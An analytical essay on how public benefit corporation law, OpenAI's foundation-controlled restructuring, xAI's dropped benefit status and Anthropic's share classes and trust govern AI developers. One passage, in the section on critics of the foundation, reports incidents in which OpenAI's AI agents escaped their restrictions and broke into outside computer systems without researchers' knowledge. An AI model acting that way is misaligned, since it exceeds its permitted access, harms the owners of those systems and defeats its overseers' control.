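Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must weigh other people's interests against those of its shareholders. OpenAI's directors in 2023 had no shareholders and were bound instead by a charity's purpose. The Delaware General Assembly created the PBC form in 2013 for companies incorporated in the state, which include most American start-ups with venture capital. Anthropic is a Delaware PBC, and OpenAI completed its conversion to one in October 2025, according to Fortune (2026). The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicted that Anthropic's listing would make it the most valuable PBC.

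### The purpose and the balance

Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* defines a public benefit corporation (PBC) as a for-profit company whose charter names at least one specific public benefit. Almost any good effect on people other than shareholders qualifies, and so does reducing a bad one. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's filing to sell shares to the public, identifies its chosen benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for the long-term good of humanity.

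Section 365 requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit stated in the charter. It sets no weights or order of priority, so a board could favour profit in one decision and safety in the next and comply both times.

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may also help employees or the public, but only as a way to benefit shareholders. In *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P.* (Cook, 2026), the state's Court of Chancery restated that rule and contrasted it with the rule for public benefit corporations (PBCs). For example, a PBC's board can delay an unsafe product even if it expects shareholders to end up poorer, while an ordinary board can do so because a scandal would cost shareholders more than the delay.

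### How the law protects directors

Under the same section, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Humanity is the named beneficiary of Anthropic's purpose, but people who are not shareholders cannot sue its directors for neglecting that purpose.

The statute provides a safe harbour for directors' duties to the company and its shareholders. A director who balances the three interests meets those duties if the decision is "both informed and disinterested" and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

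Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, unless it would in an ordinary company. A director whose wealth is mostly in company shares can therefore vote to put profit first and still count as disinterested. Some rules let companies excuse directors from paying damages and cover their legal costs. Under those rules, a failure to balance the required interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty if the director has no conflict of interest, unless the company's charter expressly says it does.

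### Who receives the report and who may sue

At least every two years, the company must give its shareholders a statement on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement sets out the board's objectives, the standards the board adopted to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The directors therefore assess the company by standards they chose themselves. The statute doesn't require more frequent reports, publication, or certification by an outsider, but Fan and Nguyen point out that a charter or bylaws can.

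Only shareholders who own at least 2 per cent of the company's shares, alone or together, can sue to enforce the directors' balancing duty. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is 2 per cent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is lower. The $2 million threshold therefore applies to any listed company worth more than $100 million.

In a private AI developer worth $500 billion, the 2 per cent stake needed to enforce the directors' duty in court is worth $10 billion, which only a few of the largest investors could muster. Once the company lists, $2 million of shares is enough, or 0.0004 per cent of the company. That is still a higher bar than in an ordinary company, where shareholders who sue on the company's behalf need no minimum holding, according to Open Casebook's *Public Benefit Corporations*.

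The subchapter also gives no public official a power to enforce the balance, such as Delaware's attorney general had over OpenAI's old charity.

### The first ruling

For thirteen years, directors had to guess how judges would read these provisions. According to Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, there was no direct case law until 29 July 2026, when Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook decided a dispute about MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students.

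MPower ran short of cash in January 2025 and risked breaching the terms of its loans. Two investment funds, which already held about a quarter of its stock and nearly $109 million of its debt, offered $20 million in exchange for the right to convert the debt into shares. The conversion price ended up at $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in the last funding round, and converting could raise the funds' holding to nearly 85 per cent. A committee of three independent directors hired its own lawyers and bankers, looked for other offers and approved the deal. Holders of more than half the stock had objected and asked for a shareholder vote, but never got one.

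Shareholders with nearly 30 per cent sued, complaining that the committee had not searched hard enough for a better deal. When directors of an ordinary company sell control of it, they must seek the best price reasonably available, a rule lawyers call *Revlon* after a 1986 case. Cook held that PBC directors have no such duty, because pursuing price alone is incompatible with balancing competing interests. He left open whether judges should examine a PBC's sale of control more closely than its other decisions, and dismissed the case under the safe harbour.

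The shareholders had conceded that the directors were disinterested and had not been grossly negligent. Cook held that to show the directors were uninformed, a plaintiff must plead facts about the three interests they had to balance. The shareholders' complaint about the search for offers concerned only shareholders' financial interests. For the final condition, Cook borrowed the test for corporate waste, under which a company would "literally have to get nothing whatsoever for what it gave", but MPower had received money it urgently needed.

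The shareholders also argued that the committee had done no balancing. They raised this too late and without evidence, and they had never used their legal right to request the company's records. Cook observed that the statute would probably have stopped them from calling such a failure bad faith anyway.

This was a dispute between investors over price, and nobody was trying to enforce the mission. MPower's students could not have sued under the statute even if the deal had harmed them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the Harvard chapter on OpenAI's drift, reports that suits over a PBC's purpose are very rare. Because so few people can sue, that rarity is poor evidence that directors are behaving well. Empirical work is also sparse. Citing works including law professor Jens Dammann's 2024 study of listed PBCs, the chapter raises doubts that the form can hold directors accountable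 if they abandon the people it is meant to protect.

### A delayed model and an early one

Suppose a listed PBC worth $500 billion has a purpose like Anthropic's and a new model that would earn $500 million a month. Its safety staff want four more months to test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. One board agrees to wait, giving up $2 billion in earnings, while another board with the same advice releases the model at once.

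A shareholder with $2 million of stock could sue the first board but would almost certainly lose. If the directors read the revenue forecast and the safety staff's reasons, they were informed. They were disinterested unless one of them had a conflict, for example a large stake in a rival that gained from the delay. The $2 billion was not wasted, because the company got four months of testing in return. An ordinary company's board would probably win too, because judges do not second-guess business decisions that directors make with care and without a conflict. But it would have to defend the delay as good for shareholders in the long run, whereas the PBC's directors could write in the minutes that they expected shareholders to lose money from it.

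Few shareholders would want to sue the second board, which has just made them money. A shareholder who cared about the mission could ask for the company's records. If the records showed that the directors had heard the warning and judged that the revenue and the benefits to users outweighed it, the safe harbour would very likely protect them. The directors could even cite the company's public benefit purpose in their defence, since revenue pays for safety research.

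The shareholder would have a better case if the directors had never asked about the tests, but would probably still have to show gross negligence, which Delaware judges treat as close to recklessness. Read literally, Cook's wording might also require proof that the directors were uninformed about all three interests, so a board that studied the revenue closely and ignored the danger would be safe. That reading is hard to reconcile with a duty to balance, and a later judge may well reject it. Even a successful plaintiff might get only a court order, because charters commonly excuse directors from damages for carelessness, and the order could come too late to undo a model's effects.

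People injured by the model could sue the company for their own injuries. Fortune reports several wrongful death suits against OpenAI that allege ChatGPT contributed to self-harm and violence. Such suits may deter a careless release, but people could bring them against any company, not just a public benefit corporation, and only after the harm has occurred.

### What the form adds

Defenders of public benefit corporations (PBCs) can point to Twitter's 2022 sale to Elon Musk. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay (2026) that Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum. A public benefit charter is meant to avoid that situation, and Cook's ruling supports this defence because it frees a PBC's directors from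 having to take the highest price.

The public benefit form may also help the directors Hart and Zingales had in mind, who wrongly believe that ordinary corporate law requires them to maximise profit. A charter that names another purpose makes that mistake less likely and gives cautious directors something to cite when colleagues say they have no legal choice. Simmerman and colleagues conclude that informed, disinterested boards should have "significant protection and flexibility". Their law firm, Wilson Sonsini, represents Anthropic in its share offering, but Wachtell Lipton (2026), another corporate law firm, also read the ruling as confirming substantial protection.

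Disclosure also has some value. If a board promises to have outsiders test every major model and then reports that they tested half, shareholders and journalists have a specific failure to ask about. A board that promises only to "advance responsible AI" gives them much less to ask about. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, argued that Anthropic's mission needs "machinery" as well as a declaration.

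Critics reply that the form enlarges managerial discretion, the range of decisions executives can take without anyone able and willing to stop them. They also say it adds nobody to watch how executives use that discretion. Berle made a similar objection in 1932 to the law professor Merrick Dodd, who wanted managers to serve the wider public. Berle thought it unwise to release managers from their duty to shareholders before they had an enforceable duty to somebody else. The Harvard chapter adds that the form may be nearly redundant, because ordinary directors already have wide freedom to consider people other than shareholders. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit is costly.

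The critics have the better argument on enforcement. The defence of the public benefit corporation (PBC) is strongest for a sale of control, where the form changes what directors must do. It is much weaker for everyday decisions about a model, where ordinary corporate law already defers to directors. The safe harbour also doesn't protect directors from being voted out. Shareholders who resent a $2 billion delay may be unable to win in court, but if they elect the board, they can replace it with one that will release the model. How much profit a PBC's directors can forgo in practice therefore depends mostly on who appoints them.

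### Leaving the status, and how xAI did it

Shareholders can also end the obligation altogether by voting to abandon PBC status. Section 363 once set special voting rules for adopting or abandoning that status, and in 2017 the threshold was two-thirds. The section's heading in Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) also listed "appraisal rights", which let dissenting shareholders have a court value their shares and make the company buy them. Amendments in 2020 removed these rules, and section 363 now deals only with mergers involving nonprofits.

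A company now becomes, or stops being, a public benefit corporation through the ordinary procedure for amending its charter. The board proposes the change, and holders of a majority of the voting shares must approve it, unless the charter requires a larger majority. A proposal with 60 per cent support, which would have failed under the old rule, now passes. A shareholder with 50.1 per cent of the votes can approve the change alone, but only if the board proposes it. At Anthropic, a trust has the power to elect most of the directors.

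Elon Musk incorporated his AI company, xAI, in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact" on society and the environment. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment and a published report, more than Delaware requires. But Fan and Nguyen found that Musk was xAI's only director, so no other director could object if he changed course.

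xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation in May 2024, according to state records cited in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Musk was then in litigation with OpenAI. The change drew no public attention until 2025, when the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology uncovered the filings and CNBC reported them. Experts said that xAI had never published the impact reports expected of a public benefit corporation. xAI had merged with Musk's social network X before CNBC's report, and SpaceX later absorbed it.

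Outsiders had continued to treat xAI as a benefit corporation for about a year. Fan and Nguyen described it as one in a law journal in spring 2025, and Musk's own lawyer did the same that May in a court filing against OpenAI.

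## OpenAI after its 2025 restructuring: a foundation that appoints the board

The OpenAI Foundation, the renamed nonprofit whose board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, has the sole power to appoint directors of OpenAI's public benefit corporation and can replace them at any time. It has this power even though it owned only 26 per cent of the company when the restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. Most of the company's directors also sit on the foundation's board, so largely the same people direct the company and supervise it for the charity.

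### How two attorneys general changed the plan

In December 2024, OpenAI had announced a different plan, in which its for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation and the nonprofit would give up control and become a "significant" shareholder. According to Fried and Reiter, legal scholars at Harvard, one apparent reason was that the Japanese investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on ending the cap on investors' profits.

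The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates, supervise its charitable assets. After talks with their offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, but the restructuring still removed the profit cap.

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, reviewed the plans for a year with help from outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. She then issued a statement of no objection in return for commitments listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, put similar terms into a signed memorandum with OpenAI (California Attorney General, 2025).

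### What the foundation owns

At closing, Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent of the company, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The foundation's 26 per cent was worth about $130 billion, which implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025 the foundation had $140.2 billion in equity and another $26.8 billion in rights to shares.

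OpenAI's published ownership percentages apply only to the date the restructuring closed. At the $852 billion valuation reported in June 2026, an undiluted 26 per cent stake would be worth about $222 billion, but each sale of new shares reduces the foundation's percentage unless the foundation buys enough of them to maintain it.

The foundation also holds a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The further the price is above that level, the more shares the foundation gets. If OpenAI issued no new shares, a tenfold rise would make the company worth $5 trillion.

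Critics dispute whether the nonprofit got a fair deal. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that it had given up most of the profits it was entitled to. He compared the outcome to talking a mugger down from taking all your money to taking half.

Whether the nonprofit is better off under the new terms depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps had limited investors to $1 trillion in total, and ignore the warrant and any other share of profits the nonprofit had. If the company eventually paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the old terms but would receive $2.6 trillion from its 26 per cent stake. If the company paid out $800 billion, it would have received nothing under the old terms but would receive $208 billion under the new ones. The break-even point in this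 example is about $1.35 trillion. The nonprofit has therefore given up much of what it would have received if OpenAI became enormously valuable in return for a share of smaller payouts, which is a strange trade for a charity that expects to build a technology capable of most economically valuable work.

### How it chooses the directors

The foundation controls the company through a special class of stock, Class N, which carries the sole right to appoint directors. Fried and Reiter report that under the company's charter a single Class N share is enough to exercise this right. The foundation could therefore sell nearly all its ordinary stock and still appoint every director.

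The other shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months if holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the foundation agree. When the restructuring closed, Microsoft held about 36 per cent of the stock outside the foundation, so if every share carries the same vote, the others could not reach two-thirds without Microsoft. The foundation can also immediately fill the empty seats with people of its choice. Fried and Reiter think the removal power has "little bite".

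Under the California memorandum, the company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its material assets, issue more Class N shares or weaken the rights attached to them. The same applies to creating stock that carries a vote on directors, with exceptions for some Class B shares, such as those issued in acquisitions. These vetoes prevent the company's board or its investors from removing the foundation's right to appoint directors, but the memorandum leaves the foundation's own board free to give up that right.

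### What the foundation can stop

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the whole enterprise develops and releases models. It can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Bonta's memorandum also requires a contract between the foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security. The committee can therefore stop a model without dismissing anyone. This is a more specific power than the old nonprofit board used in 2023, when its main response to distrust of the chief executive was to dismiss him.

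A second condition requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests. The usual duty to balance the two therefore does not apply to these issues. If delaying a model by four months would cost $2 billion in earnings, the directors may not count that as a loss to shareholders.

The rule probably constrains directors less than it seems to. A director who wants an early release can still argue that it serves the mission, for example because revenue pays for safety research. Someone also has to decide whether a question concerns safety, and in most cases that will be the same board. Fried and Reiter expect many questions to qualify because so many AI projects raise safety issues. That would give cautious directors a great deal of freedom without compelling the others to be cautious.

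Some critics noticed that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. Jesse Fried told Gioino (2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*) that he did not think this mattered much, since the attorneys general still require the foundation to attend to safety. The charter mentions safe development only as something the company "may" support.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

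When the restructuring closed, the foundation had eight directors, and seven of them also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the safety committee. The attorneys general required that the committee's chair stay off the company's board. Kolter may attend the company's board and committee meetings and receives the same information as its directors, but he has no vote.

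In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY to the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). In September the foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its own board and the safety committee, but he is only an observer on the company's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later advised the US government on testing AI models. If nobody else has left or changed seats, nine of the foundation's eleven directors now sit on both boards.

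Christiano's appointment meets the Delaware commitment to have, within a year, at least two foundation directors who do not sit on the company's board. California's narrower wording calls for "at least one current NFP director" besides the committee's chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read literally, "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, and Christiano was not. Bonta may well accept a newcomer, who is arguably more independent than a director moved from one board to the other.

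OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because directors who attend the company's meetings learn more about its models than a separate charity board would, and OpenAI's directors knew too little in 2023. But Kolter's position shows that a foundation director can have this information without having a vote on the company's board.

The drawback is that the foundation's directors are mostly supervising themselves. If the company's board approves a risky launch, nine of the eleven people who could replace that board took part in the decision or were entitled to. A majority on the foundation's board is six votes, so the other two, Kolter and Christiano, would need at least four of the nine to agree that their own board had gone wrong. This makes for a weak version of Fama and Jensen's separation between managing decisions and controlling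 them.

California requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but a director who sits on both boards can be fully independent of Altman's management and still review a decision they voted for. Employees and managers do not count as independent, and the company's board judges whether a director has any other compromising tie. The memorandum also requires directors who serve on both boards to take yearly training on their separate duties from the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

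Altman has a seat on both boards. Under ordinary majority rules, five of the nine company directors could dismiss him as chief executive, or six foundation directors could appoint a company board that would. Gioino's account of Fried's views overstates Altman's influence when it describes the current board as his own selection. Adam D'Angelo voted to dismiss him in 2023 and is still a director, and Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, joined through the settlement that ended the crisis. Still, later recruits presumably knew what had happened to the directors who challenged Altman.

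### What the attorneys general can still do

Most public benefit corporations have no public official who can enforce their mission. OpenAI has two such officials because a charity controls it. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity".

The foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a weakening of its own right to appoint the board, or a move of either organization's headquarters out of the state. The attorney general may hire experts to examine the proposal and charge the cost to the foundation. Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a foundation committee must be available twice a year. The company must publish a report on its progress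 towards the mission every year, while Delaware's statute requires only a statement to shareholders every two years. A San Francisco court settles disputes over the memorandum, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

The memorandum gives the attorney general time to object and grounds for going to court, but no veto. Delaware's commitments also include advance notice of significant governance changes. Neither official can choose a director. Fried and Reiter doubt that the two offices will always have the will, the means or the political influence to act. The reimbursement clause helps with the means, but only for transactions that require notice.

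An attorney general can stop a charity from giving up control if the political will exists. In 2002 the trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey tried to sell the company, but it abandoned the sale after Pennsylvania's attorney general obtained a court order against it. The attorney general was responding to local fears for jobs, which people could understand without technical expertise. An attorney general would find it much harder to take up a dispute over whether OpenAI had tested a model properly.

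### What the verdict in Musk's lawsuit left open

Elon Musk sued in August 2024, after dropping an earlier version of the case, seeking to remove Altman from the leadership and undo the conversion. When the two states' attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead, his lawyer Marc Toberoff told Bloomberg Law (*Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring*, 2025) that they could not "sanitize" unlawful conduct with a "hastily arranged deal", though Delaware's review had taken a year.

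On 18 May 2026 a federal jury found that Musk had filed too late, and the judge dismissed the case (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). The jury did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had misused a charity's assets or broken promises to Musk, or whether Altman was fit to lead the company. No court has accepted or rejected the former directors' testimony about his candour. An appeal would have to overturn the finding on timing before any court could reach those questions.

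The verdict removed the most immediate threat to the new structure but did not endorse it. The attorneys general were not parties to the case, and Bonta's memorandum reserves his rights, so Musk's delay in suing does not prevent either office from acting.

### The planned stock-market listing

On 8 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed for a listing with the Securities and Exchange Commission. It added that the listing "may be a while" because some plans would be easier as a private company. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff to expect the listing in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In September Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, citing the work that safety and alignment would require (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). In December Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president,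 called 2027 "most likely" in an interview (Lichtenberg, 2026, *OpenAI's 'leader in waiting' Greg Brockman on going public*).

Outsiders cannot yet read the draft prospectus, including any terms on voting rights or Altman's shareholding. American rules require a company to publish its filing at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares to investors.

Under the 2025 terms, people who buy OpenAI's shares will get a claim on its profits but almost no say over its board. Investors have accepted similar terms from founders, but a founder with a large stake usually wants the share price to rise. The foundation that controls OpenAI must sometimes ignore the share price. Fried told Gioino that if this depresses the price, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. The attorneys general, who are elected, would then have to decide how much the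 charity's control is worth to the public, and a very large share sale would depend on their decision.

### Guardians who may do too little or too much

Fried and Reiter's main argument concerns self-appointed mission guardians, their term for directors or trustees who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a public purpose. Critics usually say that such guardians do too little to resist commercial pressure, a criticism also made in the Harvard chapter on amoral drift. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen, but argue that guardians can also do too much. Because investors cannot replace them, guardians may harm investors and also damage the mission they were defending, a combination Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

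Their precedent is Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker that the consumer-goods group Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to an independent board whose members chose their successors and guarded the brand's "social mission", while Unilever kept control of operations and finance. The two sides settled their disputes privately for about twenty years. In July 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and years of litigation followed. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories Israel controls, the opposite of what the board had wanted.

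The independent directors eventually lost their seats as well. Unilever spun off its ice-cream business in 2025, and the new parent, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, imposed a nine-year term limit that disqualified the board's chair and two other independent directors. The others resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. The former directors have challenged these changes in court.

Fried and Reiter count OpenAI's 2023 crisis as the second case because the directors put investors' money at risk and researchers known for their interest in safety later left to start competing companies.

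Charities and foundations control many other companies without such trouble, but Fried and Reiter argue that those examples should not reassure OpenAI's investors.

| Company | Who controls it | What the controller is for | Outside investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity | Yes |
| Hershey | A charitable trust with about 80% of the votes | Funding a school | Yes |
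| Novo Nordisk | Novo Nordisk Foundation | Keeping the company stable and funding research and other good causes | Yes |
| Bosch | An industrial trust with 93% of the votes | Running the group, whose dividends mostly go to a charity | No, apart from the founder's family |
| Mozilla | Mozilla Foundation | A public mission | No |

*Companies controlled by a trust or foundation, mainly from Fried and Reiter.*

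Hershey's trustees also choose their own successors, but their duty is to keep money flowing to the school, so they want much the same thing from the company as other shareholders. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the Danish drug maker, also depends on the company's profits to fund its research grants. Bosch and Mozilla can put other aims ahead of profit because they have few or no outside investors. OpenAI does have outside investors, and its controller's purpose may require it to give up those investors' profits.

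The contrast with Hershey is useful but imperfect, because OpenAI's foundation also depends on the company's success. Nearly all its wealth is in the company's stock. Its chair announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health and to making society more resilient to AI (Taylor 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*), and a director who blocks a lucrative model reduces what the foundation can give away. OpenAI has therefore acquired some of Hershey's financial alignment with investors. People who worry that the guardians will do too little see this as part of the problem.

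### How much three companies can show

Fried and Reiter found only three companies with investors and guardians whose aims conflict so sharply: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors cannot dismiss the guardians at the first two, and both had a crisis. If such arrangements had a one-in-four chance of failing badly, both would fail one time in sixteen. Two crises in two cases are some evidence that the risk isn't tiny, but they are consistent with almost any risk from substantial to near certain. The crises also drew attention to these companies in the first place. Fried and Reiter do not claim that guardians will always fail, and say they do not know whether OpenAI's are good for society. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss.

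The harm to investors is less clear than the phrase "double trouble" implies. Gioino puts the fall in Unilever's market value at $20 billion to $26 billion in the months after the announcement, but Unilever's unpopular bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer-health business became public in the same period. OpenAI's investors faced a serious risk of loss, but those who stayed invested then saw the company's valuation rise about tenfold between February 2024 and June 2026.

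A more serious difficulty is that both boards failed because other people could defeat them. Ben & Jerry's directors could announce a policy, but Unilever controlled the assets needed to reverse it. OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman, but the staff could leave for Microsoft. Fried and Reiter themselves suggest that the Ben & Jerry's board may have misunderstood the limits of its power. On this reading, both boards could start a conflict but lacked the power to win it. Letting investors dismiss the directors would prevent the conflict but would not protect the mission.

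Fried and Reiter expect little confrontation at OpenAI in the short run, which is close to the usual criticism. The new directors presumably got their seats because people expected them to behave differently from the old ones. Competitors have caught up, so holding back one company would do less good, and engineers can still take an abandoned project elsewhere. Fried and Reiter worry about the long run, because nobody can predict who will sit on the board then. At Ben & Jerry's, the first independent directors gave no hint of what their successors would do two decades later.

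### Critics who think the foundation is too weak

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman counts against his claim, since the nonprofit's directors did try to impose their judgment. But they failed, and the people who have run the foundation since then also run the company's board.

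The safety committee is the better test, because it can act without dismissing anyone. In September 2026 OpenAI faced criticism over incidents in which its AI agents had escaped their restrictions and broken into outside computer systems without its researchers' knowledge. Relaying a TechCrunch report, Сизов (2026) noted in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that the committee has the final word on releases and that Kolter had made no public comment on the incidents. Without such a comment, outsiders could not tell whether the committee had done anything. A published record of the launches it had delayed or changed would answer Weissman better than another description of its powers, and the yearly report that California requires would be an obvious place for one.

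For the next few years, the evidence favours the view that the foundation is too weak. It has strong formal powers, but its board mostly overlaps with the company's and it has a large financial interest in growth. Separating the boards further would reduce that weakness, but it would also bring in directors who know the business less well and are more willing to confront it, a risk that worries Fried and Reiter. Christiano's appointment is a small step towards separation. On joining, he wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He has one of eleven votes on the foundation's board and none on the company's. His seat on the safety committee probably gives him more influence than his board vote, if his colleagues on the committee are willing to stop a release.

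## Anthropic: a founders' share and a trust that elects the board

Control of Anthropic rests mainly on two shares of stock, neither of which entitles its holder to any of the profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, uses one share to elect most of the directors. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds the other, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on almost all other shareholder decisions. The investors who own most of Anthropic have very little control over it. At OpenAI, by contrast, a single foundation appoints the whole board and also owns a large part of the stock.

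### The November 2026 listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Two days earlier, the company had planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the offering had closed with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each. Buyers paid about $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to Anthropic and the rest to a few existing shareholders.

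The IPO price of $83 a share valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). That implies roughly 18 billion shares, of which buyers in the largest public offering in history acquired about 6 per cent. Trading opened at $111.50, which briefly put the company's value above $2 trillion, but the price had fallen to about $95 by mid-afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

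Seven suppliers and partners, including Google, Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA, bought another $26 billion of non-voting stock at the same price in a private sale.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic has five classes of common stock. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described them when the company published its prospectus in October. In the table, "general vote" means any vote put to shareholders as a whole, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose.

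| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits and sale value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and other shareholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Full |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F | The founders' company (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Same as Class A |
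| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, with no general vote | None |

*Anthropic's classes of common stock at its listing, from Anthropic and Lichtenberg.*

Class N stock carries no votes at Anthropic, whereas at OpenAI it carries the sole right to appoint directors. If a partner sells its Anthropic Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally become Class A shares with one vote each, but this only spreads the 49.9 per cent among more holders.

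Anthropic also put 846.8 million Class N shares into its own charitable fund. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the fund will give to philanthropic organisations and may support people AI has harmed, such as workers who have lost their jobs to it. The fund is separate from the trust, and its shares give it no say in how Anthropic behaves.

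In its prospectus, Anthropic warned buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a shareholder vote.

### How large the founders' wedge is

Anthropic's seven co-founders own roughly a tenth of its equity. Each has about 240 million Class A shares, so together they own about 1.68 billion. The charitable fund's 846.8 million shares are about 5 per cent of the company, which implies a total of about 16.9 billion shares. The listing price implies a total of 18 billion, which would put the founders' stake at a little over 9 per cent.

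The founders hold a tenth of the equity and 50.1 per cent of the general vote, a wedge of about 40 percentage points. Their Class A shares add at least five more points if all seven vote them the same way. Those votes would matter mainly if a decision required more than a simple majority.

The founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their Anthropic equity. That would leave each with 48 million shares and the group with 336 million, just under 2 per cent of the company. The founders' company would still have 50.1 per cent of the general vote, so the wedge between its votes and the founders' equity would grow to about 48 points. These votes do not come from stock the founders could give away, so they would not lose them by donating equity, as founders at most companies would. Issuing more shares does not dilute the votes either.

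A gift of ordinary shares may not transfer their votes. Rijo (2026) found, in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, that the contracts Anthropic filed with its prospectus include two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei, the chief executive, vote the stock of two charities.

The pledge also reduces how much the founders lose when a decision lowers the company's value. Suppose they delay a model and the delay takes $2 billion off the value of the company. With a tenth of the equity, they lose $200 million together, or nearly $29 million each. After the gift, they lose about $40 million together, or less than $6 million each, and each still has stock worth about $4 billion at the offer price. A founder who wants to put safety first can therefore do so at little personal cost. Jensen and Meckling's argument implies that the same founder would also lose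 little by wasting $2 billion, since other shareholders bear 98 per cent of the loss in either case.

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's leaders had not previously had extra voting power. A Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (2026), put Amodei's stake at about 2 per cent, but 240 million shares is closer to 1.4 per cent. The company asked its existing shareholders to approve the plan in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

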